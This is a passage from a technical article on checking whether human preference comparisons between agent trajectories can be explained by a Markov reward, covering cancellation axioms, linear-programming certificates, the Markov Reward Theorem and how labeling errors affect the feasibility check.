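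Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found that a ranking comes from adding up numbers assigned to the elements exactly when it satisfies every cancellation condition. Each condition forbids a certain number of comparisons in which the winners, taken together, contain the same elements equally often as the losers. Dana Scott restated the conditions in *Measurement structures and linear inequalities* (1964), and most later work uses his version. His proof separates sets of vectors with a plane, as *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) notes, so it uses the same geometry as Gordan's theorem.

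Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009) show in *Constructive Decision Theory* that if the winners and losers must be the same whole objects, cancellation is equivalent to transitivity plus the trivial requirement that each object is at least as good as itself. If only the parts must match, the condition is stronger and can fail even when the preferences contain no cycle. Such a failure is an exchange violation.

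A complete ranking compares every pair of trajectories, but real comparison data omit most pairs. Suppose there is one state and the only comparison ranks aa above bb. Every Markov reward that fits must also rank ac above bc. The certificate against the opposite answer contains aa over bb once and bc over ac twice. Because the missing pair appears twice, Scott's condition can't help here, since it infers the answer to one pair in the bag from the answers to all the others. A generalized condition for incomplete rankings allows such repetitions. Harrison-Trainor, Holliday and Icard (2016), in *A note on cancellation axioms for comparative probability*, prove that this condition is stronger than Scott's, given the other usual axioms. Gordan's theorem already covers this case because its weights can be any non-negative numbers.

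### Why a short list of conditions is not enough

Checking for a few simple patterns would be a convenient way to test the Markov hypothesis. The most familiar pattern is transitivity, which the running example satisfies. In the swap test, we replace a part that both trajectories share and check whether the preference stays the same. The running example fails this test because changing the shared first action from 1 to 2 reverses the preference between the second actions.

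Preferences can pass both tests and still fit no Markov reward. Blume and colleagues give a ranking of nine two-part objects, which we can read as two-step trajectories with actions a, b and c. From best to worst it is

aa, ab, ba, bb, ca, ac, bc, cb, cc.

The ranking has no cycles, and a beats b and b beats c at either step, whatever the other action is. But it also puts ab over ba, bc over cb, and ca over ac. If a reward produced this ranking, we could compare how much more each action is worth at the first step than at the second. This difference would have to be larger for a than for b by the first comparison, larger for b than for c by the second, and larger for c than for a by the third, which is impossible. A discount could explain any one of these comparisons, but even a stage-dependent reward can't produce all three.

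Contradictions of this kind can involve many more comparisons. Conder and Slinko counted 169,444 rankings that have no cycles and satisfy de Finetti's axiom for the equivalent of six gates, with every token worth having and the tokens numbered from best to worst. Of these, 45,257 (27%) do not come from adding up values. All but 270 of those 45,257 contain a contradiction among four comparisons, and in the other 270 the smallest contradiction takes five. With seven gates, they found rankings in which no six comparisons contradict each other but some seven do. In another seven-gate ranking, the smallest contradiction uses seven different comparisons, one of them twice. These figures don't measure how often real people's preferences fail to come from adding up values, since those preferences aren't drawn at random from all possible rankings.

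Slinko explains that finitely many cancellation conditions suffice for a problem of fixed size, but no finite set of them suffices for every size. His survey includes a theorem for collections of a fixed size, which correspond to undiscounted visit counts of trajectories of equal length. For n > 3 kinds of element, with one small exception, some inconsistent rankings pass the swap test, and every contradiction in them involves at least n − 1 different comparisons. With one state and 40 actions, a tester could therefore check every set of 38 comparisons and miss the problem. If all trajectories have the same length, linear algebra guarantees that a contradiction in this example never needs more than 40 different comparisons.

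The difficulty does not depend on rewards being Markov. Scott and Suppes (1958), in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, studied judgments about which of two differences in utility is larger. They point out that choice probabilities can provide such judgments. If someone picks A over B more reliably than C over D, the first difference is presumably larger. In their example, ten items stand in a row. The four gaps between neighbors in the first five items equal the four gaps in the last five, in a different order, but the span of the first five is judged smaller than the span of the last five. Any nine of the items fit a utility scale, but all ten together do not. They extend this to every larger even number of items, so no check on groups of a fixed size is enough to establish that a utility scale exists.

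The linear program does not need these lists. It searches over all possible weights at once, so a single run tests every cancellation condition that the data could violate.

### Finding a small contradiction

A certificate may include more comparisons than it needs. Suppose the labeler of the running example compares each trajectory that has two different actions with each that repeats an action:

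1. 12 over 22
2. 12 over 11
3. 21 over 11
4. 21 over 22

Giving each comparison a weight of ¼ is a valid certificate, but comparisons 2 and 4 already contradict each other, and so do 1 and 3. In optimization, an irreducible infeasible subsystem is a set of requirements that can't all hold together but can once any one of them is removed. *Lower Bounds for Minimum-Cardinality Infeasible Subsystems in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (Fischetti, 2026) mentions the deletion filter as a common way to find one. The filter removes each comparison in turn and reruns the program, putting the comparison back only if the program has become feasible.

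In the example, removing comparison 1 leaves the data infeasible, so it stays out. Removing 2 as well would leave only 3 and 4, which fit a Markov reward, so 2 goes back in. Comparison 3 then stays out, and 4 goes back in. The result is comparisons 2 and 4. Testing the comparisons in reverse order would have given 1 and 3.

For a thousand comparisons, this takes a thousand runs, but we can take fewer by starting with only the comparisons that have positive weight in the certificate. The possible certificates, with weights adding up to 1, form a polyhedron, and each corner gives positive weight to exactly the members of one irreducible subset, a fact about linear systems restated in *Irreducible infeasible subsystems of semidefinite systems* (2018). The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, finishes at a corner, so its certificate is already irreducible and no further runs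 are needed. Interior-point methods often finish elsewhere and spread the weight over several contradictions, as in the four-comparison example.

A deletion filter returns the first irreducible subset it reaches, which may not be the smallest. The same data may contain one contradiction among two comparisons and another among thirty. Finding the smallest subset is NP-hard even for linear programs, as Fischetti notes. There may also be exponentially many irreducible subsets, according to *A Branch and Cut Algorithm for the Halfspace Depth Problem* (2009), so listing them all is rarely practical.

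To find the shortest contradictions, we can look first for difference vectors that are zero, and then for pairs in which one vector is a negative multiple of the other. Sorting the vectors by direction finds all such pairs quickly. If neither search finds anything, we can run the deletion filter several times with the comparisons in random order and keep the shortest result. Finding a guaranteed minimum may not be worth the extra time. Fischetti describes an experiment by Lera-Leri and colleagues in which finding the smallest subset took about ten thousand times as long as getting one from a commercial solver, and the smallest subset was more than two constraints shorter in only 7% of cases. Those problems came from auctions and scheduling, so the gap could be different for trajectory comparisons.

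### Which comparisons to ask again

If the labeler's stable preferences fit a Markov reward, at least one label in every irreducible subset must be wrong. So if two of a thousand comparisons contradict each other, we can ask only those two again. Mixing them with other questions and swapping the trajectories between left and right helps keep the labeler from repeating a remembered answer or picking the same side out of habit.

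If an answer changes, we correct the label and rerun the program, which may find another contradiction. In the four-comparison example, the two contradictions share no comparison, so at least two labels would have to be wrong. When contradictions overlap, a comparison that belongs to several of them is a good one to ask about first, since correcting it could resolve them all.

When a cycle is long, asking the labeler a new question can be better than rechecking every answer in it. If the labeler prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, then a strict preference for A over C creates a three-way cycle with D, and a strict preference for C over A creates one with B. Repeating this on longer cycles leaves fewer answers to recheck.

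If the labeler gives the same answers when asked again about every comparison in an exchange violation, the case against a Markov reward becomes stronger. But only the new answers should count as independent evidence. The program selected the original answers because they contradicted each other, and with enough comparisons, a few mistakes will almost always produce contradictions.

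## Axioms that guarantee a Markov reward

Cancellation conditions concern choices between definite trajectories, and no finite list of them is enough for problems of every size. A finite list of axioms is enough if people can also choose between lotteries, each of which produces one of several trajectories with known probabilities. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences over lotteries come from a Markov reward exactly when they satisfy five axioms. Ordinary comparison data contain no lotteries and so can test only some consequences of these axioms.

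### Four axioms about uncertainty

Bowling and colleagues work with histories, which are finite, possibly empty sequences of observation-action pairs. When the agent observes the state, these are state-action pairs and a history is a trajectory. A lottery over histories might give trajectory 12 with probability 0.3 and trajectory 21 with probability 0.7.

Four of the axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on game theory in the 1940s:

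1. **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. **Transitivity.** Someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
3. **Independence.** Mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change which of them the person prefers.
4. **Continuity.** If B is between A and C in the person's preferences, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

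Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility u for which the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Only the zero point and the unit of u are arbitrary.

The labeler in the running example can satisfy all four axioms. Suppose trajectories 12 and 21 have utility 1, all other histories have utility 0, and the labeler ranks lotteries by expected utility. No Markov reward fits these preferences, so the axioms do not guarantee one. They guarantee only the history-dependent reward described earlier, which is the change in utility at each step. In the example, this reward is 0 for the first action and 1 for a second action that differs from the first.

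### Temporal γ-indifference

The fifth axiom uses lotteries to compare the sizes of differences in utility. Suppose A is better than B by α times as much as C is better than D. Then u(A) − u(B) = α(u(C) − u(D)), or equivalently u(A) + αu(D) = u(B) + αu(C). Dividing by 1 + α turns each side into an expected utility, so the person is indifferent between a lottery that gives A with probability 1/(1 + α) and otherwise D, and one that gives B with that probability and otherwise C.

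Now let t be a single step, and write t·A for t followed by A. Temporal γ-indifference requires each step t to have a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B, the person is indifferent between these lotteries:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

In terms of utility, this means

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)(u(A) − u(B)).

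Starting with t therefore multiplies the difference in value between any two continuations by the same factor. If γ(t) = 1, both lotteries are fair coin tosses. Step t happens with the same probability in each, and the person doesn't care which of the two histories it delays.

### The Markov Reward Theorem

The theorem states that preferences over lotteries satisfy the five axioms if and only if they follow the expected value of a utility with u = 0 for the empty history and

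u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every step t and history h. The reward r is unique up to a positive factor, and γ is the function from the fifth axiom. For a history of three steps, the formula gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃).

The proof starts with the utility u that the first four axioms provide, shifted so that the empty history has utility 0. Let r(t) be the utility of the history that consists of t alone. Applying the fifth axiom with A = h and B = the empty history gives u(t·h) − r(t) = γ(t)u(h), which is the formula. Conversely, if the formula holds, then u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) and u(t·B) − γ(t)u(B) both equal r(t), and rearranging that equality gives the fifth axiom. Bowling and colleagues have also formalized the theorem in Lean 4, a programming language for computer-checked proofs.

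In this theorem, the preferences determine the discount γ(t), rather than an engineer choosing it. If γ(t) is 1 for every step, the return is a plain sum. If it is the same number below 1 for every step, the return is the usual discounted one. A value of 0 makes everything after that step irrelevant, as at the end of an episode. To guarantee a single discount, we need a stricter axiom that uses the same γ for all steps. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) and *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) both adapt the fifth axiom in this way.

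The theorem is about how someone ranks lotteries over histories, but an agent needs a policy. Bowling and colleagues connect the two by assuming that someone prefers one policy to another if, from some length onward, they always prefer the histories the first policy produces. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call this assumption natural but only one possible choice. Tests on recorded trajectories don't depend on this assumption.

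### Two earlier results

In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis had already derived a similar formula from preferences over "prospects", each a starting state together with a policy to follow from there. Pitis avoids trajectories because their uncertainty is already resolved. Suppose a robot rolls along the edge of a staircase and doesn't fall. A labeler might judge the harmless outcome or the reckless decision, and the label doesn't show which. Prospects avoid this ambiguity, but Pitis concedes that there is no obvious way to ask people about them.

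Pitis assumes that preferences over prospects do not depend on what happened before the starting state. The main additional axiom is dynamic consistency, which requires a person's ranking of plans just before an action to match their ranking just after it. These assumptions and the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms together imply that each state-action pair has a reward and a positive multiplier on expected future utility. The multiplier may exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the distant future eventually stops mattering.

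An example shows why a fixed discount is not enough. An agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back. Pitis assigns these utilities:

- staying forever on the high, middle or low path: 50, 0 and 100
- jumping from middle to low immediately: 80, or 70 after one more step on the middle path
- jumping from high to middle and then to low immediately: 70, or 60 after one more step on the high path

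With a fixed discount γ, a step along the middle path must have a reward of 70 − 80γ, and a step along the high path must have a reward of 60 − 70γ. The first reward is larger by 10(1 − γ), so staying on the middle path forever would be better than staying on the high path forever, which contradicts the assigned utilities. The utilities do fit if the discount varies: 0.5 for a step along the high path, 0.875 for a step along the middle path and 0.9 elsewhere.

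Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, return to lotteries over finite trajectories, which they consider simpler than prospects. They add one axiom, memorylessness, to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four. It requires that the preference between two lotteries stay the same when the same trajectory is put in front of both, provided both lotteries begin in the state where that trajectory ends. They note that it resembles "stationarity", a condition that the economist Tjalling Koopmans proposed in 1960. With memorylessness, the axioms yield a reward and a positive multiplier for each step. To get a plain sum of rewards, they replace memorylessness with a stronger axiom, additivity, under which swapping one continuation for another has an effect of the same size whatever came before.

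In the running example's environment, suppose someone prefers action 2 to action 1 in each state when judging that step alone. They must then prefer 22 to 11 under additivity, but they may prefer 11 under memorylessness, because taking action 1 first may make the second step count for more.

| Result | Preferences over | Main added axiom | Multiplier on the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* | a state and a policy | dynamic consistency | any positive number, with long-run discounting |
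| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | trajectories possible in the environment | memorylessness | any positive number |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | trajectories possible in the environment | additivity | 1 |
| Bowling and colleagues | all finite histories | temporal γ-indifference | from 0 to 1 |

Some sets of comparisons fit a reward only if discounts may exceed 1. One example is the earlier ranking aa, ab, ba, bb, ca, ac, bc, cb, cc, which no stage-dependent reward produces. If all discounts are below 1, ranking ab above ba requires r(a)/(1 − γ(a)), the value of repeating a forever, to be larger than r(b)/(1 − γ(b)), the value of repeating b forever. Likewise, ranking bc above cb requires b's value to exceed c's, and ranking ca above ac requires c's value to exceed a's. These three requirements contradict each other, so no reward fits, and allowing discounts of exactly 1 doesn't help. If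 discounts may exceed 1, however, rewards of 10, 5 and −1 for a, b and c, with discounts of 2.5, 0.7 and 0.9, produce the whole ranking.

The results also differ in which trajectories people must have preferences about. Bowling and colleagues include every finite sequence of steps, even ones the environment can't produce. Pitis objects that a chess agent, for example, has no reason to evaluate a game in which it plays the same pawn move over and over.

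### Optimal behavior without a reward

An agent can have an optimal policy even if no reward function expresses what people want from it. In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2024) study tasks of limited length in which the environment may depend on the whole history. They prove that an optimal policy exists whenever preferences between lotteries over trajectories satisfy completeness, transitivity and a weak form of independence. Under this weak form, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery may turn a preference into a tie but can't reverse it.

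For example, someone might rank lotteries by expected safety and use expected speed only to break ties. These preferences violate continuity because no gain in speed makes up for even a small loss of safety. No reward function, even one that depends on the whole history, can express them, but an optimal policy still exists. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman show that memoryless preferences of this kind can be represented by several reward functions ranked by priority.

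Completeness and transitivity alone do not guarantee an optimal policy. In a counterexample from Colaço Carr and colleagues, someone wants one action to be frequent if a particular opening is certain, and rare otherwise. At the start, the opening is only a possibility, so the best plan avoids the action. Once the opening has happened, the best plan uses the action, so no policy is best at both points.

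A finite set of comparisons can't reveal a violation of continuity by itself. Suppose safety and speed each have a Markov reward, and the labeler compares recordings by safety first, using speed only to break ties. Multiplying the safety reward by a large enough number and adding the speed reward gives one Markov reward that fits all the comparisons. So such priorities never make the feasibility check fail, although later comparisons may require a larger multiplier.

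### Questions for a labeler

Each axiom suggests questions that we could ask a labeler:

- **Completeness:** Show two recordings and offer the answers "A", "B", "equally good" and "I can't compare them". The last answer violates the axiom.
- **Transitivity:** Ask about A and B, B and C, and A and C.
- **Independence:** Ask for a choice between A and B. Then describe a coin toss in which heads gives C whatever the labeler chooses and tails gives the labeler's choice of A or B. The choice should be the same.
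- **Continuity:** Take a good, a middling and a bad recording. Vary the odds in a lottery between the good and the bad one until it is exactly as good as the middling one.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** Offer t·A with probability p and otherwise B, or t·B with probability p and otherwise A. Find the p at which the labeler is indifferent.

In the last case, the discount is γ(t) = (1 − p)/p, so p = 0.625 gives a discount of 0.6. To test the axiom, we repeat the question with the same t and different continuations. The labeler should be indifferent at the same p every time, unless the two continuations are equally good. A p below 0.5 means a discount above 1, which Bowling and colleagues rule out but Pitis allows.

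Bowling and colleagues describe an algorithm that uses lottery questions to construct the reward and the discount. The questions cover each step t on its own and t taken twice in a row, which makes 81 histories for ten states and four actions, including the empty history. The algorithm sorts the histories by preference and finds, for each of the others, the mixture of the best and the worst that is equally preferred. These mixtures give the utilities u, which determine r(t) = u(t) and γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1. The printed pseudocode adjusts the mixture in the wrong direction, so ordinary bisection is better there. The formula for γ(t) also fails when the reward for a step is zero, and some doubled steps are impossible, such as two actions in a row in s₀. More importantly for testing, the algorithm assumes that the axioms hold, so it would return a reward and a discount even for someone who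 violates them.

### The common-first-step test

Most comparison data consist of choices between two recordings, which don't test independence, continuity or the full fifth axiom. But one consequence of the fifth axiom can be tested without lotteries. Because γ(t) is between 0 and 1, adding the same first step t to two trajectories can preserve, shrink or erase the difference between them, but can't reverse it. If someone prefers A to B but also prefers t·B to t·A, no Markov reward fits, whatever the discounts are.

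A tie after adding the step is not a violation, since γ(t) may be zero. The original version of memorylessness didn't allow for this. Bowling and colleagues state that, given the other axioms, the original version is equivalent to their own axiom with any non-negative γ(t), but their proof covers only positive values. Shakerinava and colleagues fix this with a revised axiom in which each step either preserves the order of all continuations or makes them all equally good.

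The labeler in the running example fails this test. Whichever action they would prefer in a recording that starts in s₁, one of the two first steps reverses that preference, so we don't need to ask them. Only a negative discount, such as −1 after action 2 in s₀, could reconcile the two preferences.

The test can therefore take two forms. The direct form compares A with B and t·A with t·B. The other form, the swap test applied to openings, adds two different openings to the same pair of continuations and checks whether the preference reverses. Both openings must lead to the state in which the continuations start. If the openings are also equally long, each continuation begins at the same time step in both comparisons, so a reversal also rules out stage-dependent rewards. A reversal in the direct form doesn't rule them out, because the added step delays both continuations. In the Timer task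 described earlier, such a delay could turn a visit to the treasure zone from bad to good.

We can't apply the same test to shared endings when discounts vary between steps. Suppose action a has a reward of 1 and a discount of 0, and action b has a reward of 0 and a discount of 1. On its own, a is better. If both are followed by a step with a reward of 5, the totals are 1 for a and 5 for b, so adding the same ending can reverse a preference even when the reward is Markov.

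Like the swap test, this test can miss a contradiction. The ranking of nine trajectories passes, although no reward with discounts between 0 and 1 fits that ranking. The test also requires comparisons that share openings and continuations, which randomly chosen segments rarely do. In a simulator, a tester can produce such comparisons by replaying the same opening and then trying different continuations.

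### Axioms and the linear program

The axioms apply to every conceivable choice between lotteries, so no finite set of answers can confirm them, but a violation identifies the principle that failed. The linear program tests exactly the comparisons we have. If it is infeasible, it returns a set of conflicting labels, and we have to work out which principle they violate. A cycle violates transitivity. If the other axioms hold, an exchange violation is inconsistent with temporal γ-indifference at the discount used in the program, but another discount might still fit.

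A theorem of Colaço Carr and colleagues connects the two approaches. For fixed weights on the time steps, a Markov reward can express someone's preferences exactly when those preferences depend only on the weighted frequency of visits to each state-action pair and satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms as preferences over these frequencies. Their version uses features of the history, which may be ordinary states. The linear program relies on the first condition when it replaces each trajectory with its visit counts.

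The program loses its main advantage, linearity, when each step has its own unknown discount. The return of a three-step trajectory then contains γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃), a product of three unknowns. We can try a list of values for a single unknown discount, but with 40 state-action pairs and ten candidate discounts for each, we would have to solve 10⁴⁰ linear programs. We could instead alternate between adjusting the rewards and adjusting the discounts. If this finds a fit, a Markov reward exists, but if it doesn't, the search may have stopped too early. The common-first-step test is useful here because a single reversal rules out every choice of discounts.

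### Objections to completeness and independence

The philosopher Ruth Chang discusses values, such as justice and mercy, that may not be comparable. The completeness axiom rules this out, and the economist Robert Aumann criticized it for demanding too much of people. Replies to this objection largely accept it. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that having no preference differs from being indifferent, and they point to axiom systems without completeness. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) go further, although Abel is also an author of the Markov Reward Theorem. They advise researchers to be aware of which goals the five axioms exclude and to consider other ways of expressing goals.

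The feasibility check doesn't require completeness, because a pair that the labeler can't compare adds no inequality. But if an interface forces labelers to choose, their answers to incomparable pairs may be arbitrary, and can then conflict with the other comparisons.

The best-known objection to independence is the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, yet also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $1 million to also prefer the 11% chance of $1 million.

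Objectives with constraints can also violate independence, as Bowling and colleagues show. For example, suppose a taxi should earn as much as possible while keeping its expected energy use within a budget. Plan A earns $10 and uses exactly the budget. Plan B earns $20 but uses one unit too many, so A is better. Plan C earns nothing and uses one unit less than the budget. On average, a coin toss between B and C meets the budget and earns $10, while a toss between A and C earns only $5, so mixing each plan with C reverses the preference.

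Bowling and colleagues reply that the person must then also give up sequential consistency, a principle that is harder to reject. It requires that the best way to continue after some history should not depend on pasts that never happened. In the taxi example, someone who chose the toss between B and C would want to switch from B to A as soon as the toss had ruled out C. The reply is persuasive for a person who wants to stick to their plans, but less so for a company responsible for average energy use across thousands of trips.

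Goals that penalize variance are another difficult case. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses between a further 0 and 1. If the penalty on variance is large enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received. Bowling and colleagues attribute this to a violation of the fifth axiom and suggest adding the earlier reward to the state. The agent can then behave as desired, but the goal still isn't an expected sum of rewards. Ranking lotteries by average reward minus a variance penalty also violates independence, because variance depends on the spread of the whole lottery.

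In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) applies the independence axiom only to randomness in the environment and uses separate axioms for the agent's own random choices. An agent may then value being able to choose an action more than having a lottery select one with the same probabilities. Independence still applies to lotteries that the environment imposes, so this exception doesn't resolve the Allais paradox.

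Comparisons of definite recordings don't test the independence axiom, so someone whose preferences violate it can still pass the feasibility check. The fitted reward would rank the recordings correctly, but an agent that maximizes expected return might take gambles the person would refuse.

Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have documented many ways people's choices depart from these axioms. Bowling and colleagues respond that the theorem concerns people's goals, which are distinct from their behavior in pursuing them. This distinction is less helpful for comparison data, because labeling is also behavior. If the opening of a recording changes how a labeler perceives the rest, the labels may fail the common-first-step test even if a Markov reward expresses the labeler's goal.

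## How labeling errors break the feasibility check

The feasibility check treats every label as correct, so one mistake can reverse its result. Suppose a labeler in the running example's environment prefers action 2 in s₁ whatever came before. They prefer 12 to 11 and 22 to 21, and a Markov reward fits with a margin of 2. If they press the wrong key on the second comparison, the labels become 12 over 11 and 21 over 22, as in the running example. The margin drops to zero, and the certificate is an exchange violation. Collecting more labels can't restore feasibility, because each new comparison adds an inequality and removes none.

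An error can also hide a real violation. If the labeler who wants the two actions to differ mislabels one of the two comparisons, a Markov reward fits both recorded labels.

### How quickly contradictions appear

Suppose the labeler has a stable preference on every pair and records the opposite with probability e, independently each time. This is the simplest model of labeling errors, and the simulated labelers in *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, include it. When someone judges the same pair twice, the two labels conflict if exactly one of them is wrong. The probability of a conflict is therefore

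e(1 − e) + (1 − e)e = 2e(1 − e),

which is 18% for e = 0.1. If the labeler judges 50 pairs twice each, the chance of no conflict at all is 0.82⁵⁰, or about 0.00005. Even at an error rate of 1%, it is only 37%. A single conflict makes the program infeasible.

Labels can also contradict each other when no pair is repeated, because under a Markov reward, comparing 12 with 11 is equivalent to comparing 22 with 21. A wrong label goes unnoticed only if nothing else in the data contradicts it.

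More data makes the check less informative. Take two labelers who both have an error rate of 10%. One always prefers action 2 in s₁, so a Markov reward fits their stable preferences. The other wants the two actions to differ, so none does. Both judge the pairs 12 and 11, and 21 and 22, the same number of times:

| Labels per pair | Check fails for the Markov labeler | Check fails for the non-Markov labeler | Ratio |
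|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 82% | 4.6 |
| 2 | 34% | 98% | 2.9 |
| 5 | 65% | over 99.9% | 1.5 |
| 25 | 99.5% | over 99.9% | 1.005 |

With one label per pair, the non-Markov labeler's comparisons are 4.6 times as likely to fail the check as the Markov labeler's, so a failure is weak evidence against a Markov reward. With 25 labels per pair, both labelers' comparisons almost always fail. An "infeasible" result alone is therefore almost no evidence about the labeler's preferences when the set of noisy comparisons is large.

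### How often people contradict themselves

We can estimate e by showing people the same pair twice. In *FARPLS* (2024), 42 people compared recordings of a robot arm picking up and placing cans. Each person judged 105 different pairs and judged 10 of them again at intervals during the session. Half the people saw only the two videos side by side, and they gave the same answer 79% of the time. The other half used an interface that also showed key frames and motion measurements, and suggested a break after inconsistent answers. They gave the same answer 89% of the time but took about 40% longer. If errors are independent and equally likely on every judgment, these figures imply e ≈ 0.12 for the first group and e ≈ 0.06 for the second. The two groups did not differ significantly in how confident they felt, so a labeler's confidence is a poor guide to their error rate.

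Some of those people may have remembered their first answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbot responses, left more time between showings. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. Setting 2e(1 − e) = 0.32 gives an error rate e of 20%. With so few comparisons, a 95% confidence interval for the agreement runs from about 57% to 78%, which corresponds to error rates from 13% to 32%. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some mismatches may be ties rather than reversals.

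Participants agreed with their own earlier judgment 58.6% of the time when they had first called one response "slightly better", and 73.9% of the time when they had called it "much better". Taken separately, these figures imply error rates of about 29% and 15%. The difference could be due to chance in a sample this small, but we would expect it if people make more mistakes on close calls. The researchers kept only the strong preferences when they tested their reward model.

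If error rates do vary between pairs, the formula for a constant rate underestimates the average. For example, suppose a labeler never errs on half of the pairs and guesses on the other half. A quarter of repeated labels then conflict, so the formula gives an error rate of 15%, but the true average is 25%. Repeating a comparison also doesn't reveal mistakes that a labeler makes the same way each time. One of the simulated labelers in *B-Pref* gives more weight to the end of a clip, and a person with that habit could still give the same label every time.

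A few repeats per person are not enough to identify unreliable labelers. In *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (2025), people rated recordings of robots moving around people, and five of the questions appeared twice. The researchers discarded 8 of 34 raters for very low self-consistency, but warned that small variations in a rater's answers could greatly change a score based on so few repeats. Five repeated pairs are also too few for comparisons, because a labeler with e = 0.1 shows no conflict 37% of the time, and one with e = 0.3 shows none 7% of the time.

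Conflicting answers may also come from a change in what the labeler can see. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) asked 31 people to judge the same 25 pairs of robot paths in virtual reality, in a video from above and in a first-person video. A person's choices in any two interfaces matched 67% to 69% of the time. When they differed, people tended to choose shorter, straighter paths in the videos, and in virtual reality they tended to choose paths that kept the robot farther from the person. Some of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the view, but nobody judged a pair twice in the same interface, so we can't separate this effect from ordinary slips. de Heuvel and colleagues recommend using one interface throughout. This matters even more for a test of the Markov hypothesis, because mixing interfaces can produce contradictions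 that come from neither slips nor history.

### When an "error" is a real preference

Researchers also often measure errors by comparing people's labels with a known reward for the task. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) did this for two sets of human labels on Adroit, a simulated robot hand that manipulates a pen. They found that 60% of the labels in one set and 55% in the other contradicted the task reward, and called these figures noise ratios.

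Slips alone are unlikely to explain such figures, since someone pressing keys at random would contradict the reward only about half the time. If 60% of the labels were mistakes, reversing every label would improve the data. More plausibly, the labelers judged the motion by some other standard. Agents that Yang and colleagues trained with these labels still scored 70.2 and 89.0 on the task, but their training also included imitation of recorded behavior, so the scores don't prove that the labels were informative. In a separate experiment with a simulated four-legged robot, performance dropped when the researchers reversed close to half of the labels at random.

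If we estimate the labeling error rate by counting disagreements with a Markov reward, the test becomes circular. We want to know whether errors could explain why the labels fit no Markov reward, but this estimate counts every preference that the reward can't express as an error. It will therefore be high enough to explain away the violations we are looking for.

Several studies describe disagreements of this kind. Kim and colleagues found that, on every task, human labels often disagreed with labels computed from the task reward. In one of their maze examples, the person noticed which direction the robot was heading and chose correctly, while the computed label was wrong. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared segments of robot behavior. For pairs like the one the paper illustrates, most volunteers preferred the segment with the lower return, because high-scoring motion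 can look clumsy. The screen also showed each segment's return to help with ambiguous pairs. This may be harmless for training an agent, but it would bias a feasibility check, because volunteers who relied on the return to decide ambiguous pairs would be copying a Markov reward.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike et al., 2018) reports mistake rates of 5% to 10% for people comparing 1.7-second game clips, but doesn't explain how the mistakes were identified. It distinguishes mislabeling from cases where the labeler's goal differs from the game's score. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the labeler penalized deaths, which the score ignores. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, the labeler cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. Labels that reflect these goals are not errors in the sense of contradicting the labeler's own stable preference.

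Preferences can also disagree with the task reward without depending on history. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a 2022 study by Knox and colleagues, who found that regret predicts people's choices between segments better than the sum of rewards does. Regret is how much the behavior loses compared with the best possible behavior. Someone who judges by regret may prefer a segment that heads toward the goal to one that collects a small reward while moving away from it, which contradicts the task reward. But a segment's regret is the sum of each step's loss compared with the best action, and in a task without a time limit that loss depends only on the current state and action. These preferences therefore fit a Markov reward that differs from the task reward.

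Inconsistent feedback can be hard to distinguish from feedback that depends on history. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), 50 people gave feedback on agents playing three games. The same person often gave very different feedback on nearly identical stretches of play at least 100 steps apart. *Pref-GUIDE* presents this as strong evidence that human feedback is inconsistent, but the person had seen different play before each stretch. Someone who approves of a move the first time and is tired of it the fifth would produce the same pattern. To measure errors alone, a repeated pair should include everything that might affect the judgment, and the labeler should see it under similar conditions each time.

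A labeling error rate also assumes that labelers have stable preferences, which wrong labels contradict. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is often untrue of chatbot ratings. People may answer a question they have no opinion about, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out. The researchers expect stable preferences where one option is clearly better, and fewer of them on questions of value. In their data, dropping the most inconsistent raters shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale, so the inconsistent answers did not average out. If a labeler has no preference between two trajectories, neither label is wrong, and the pair should add no inequality to the feasibility check.

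### Slack variables

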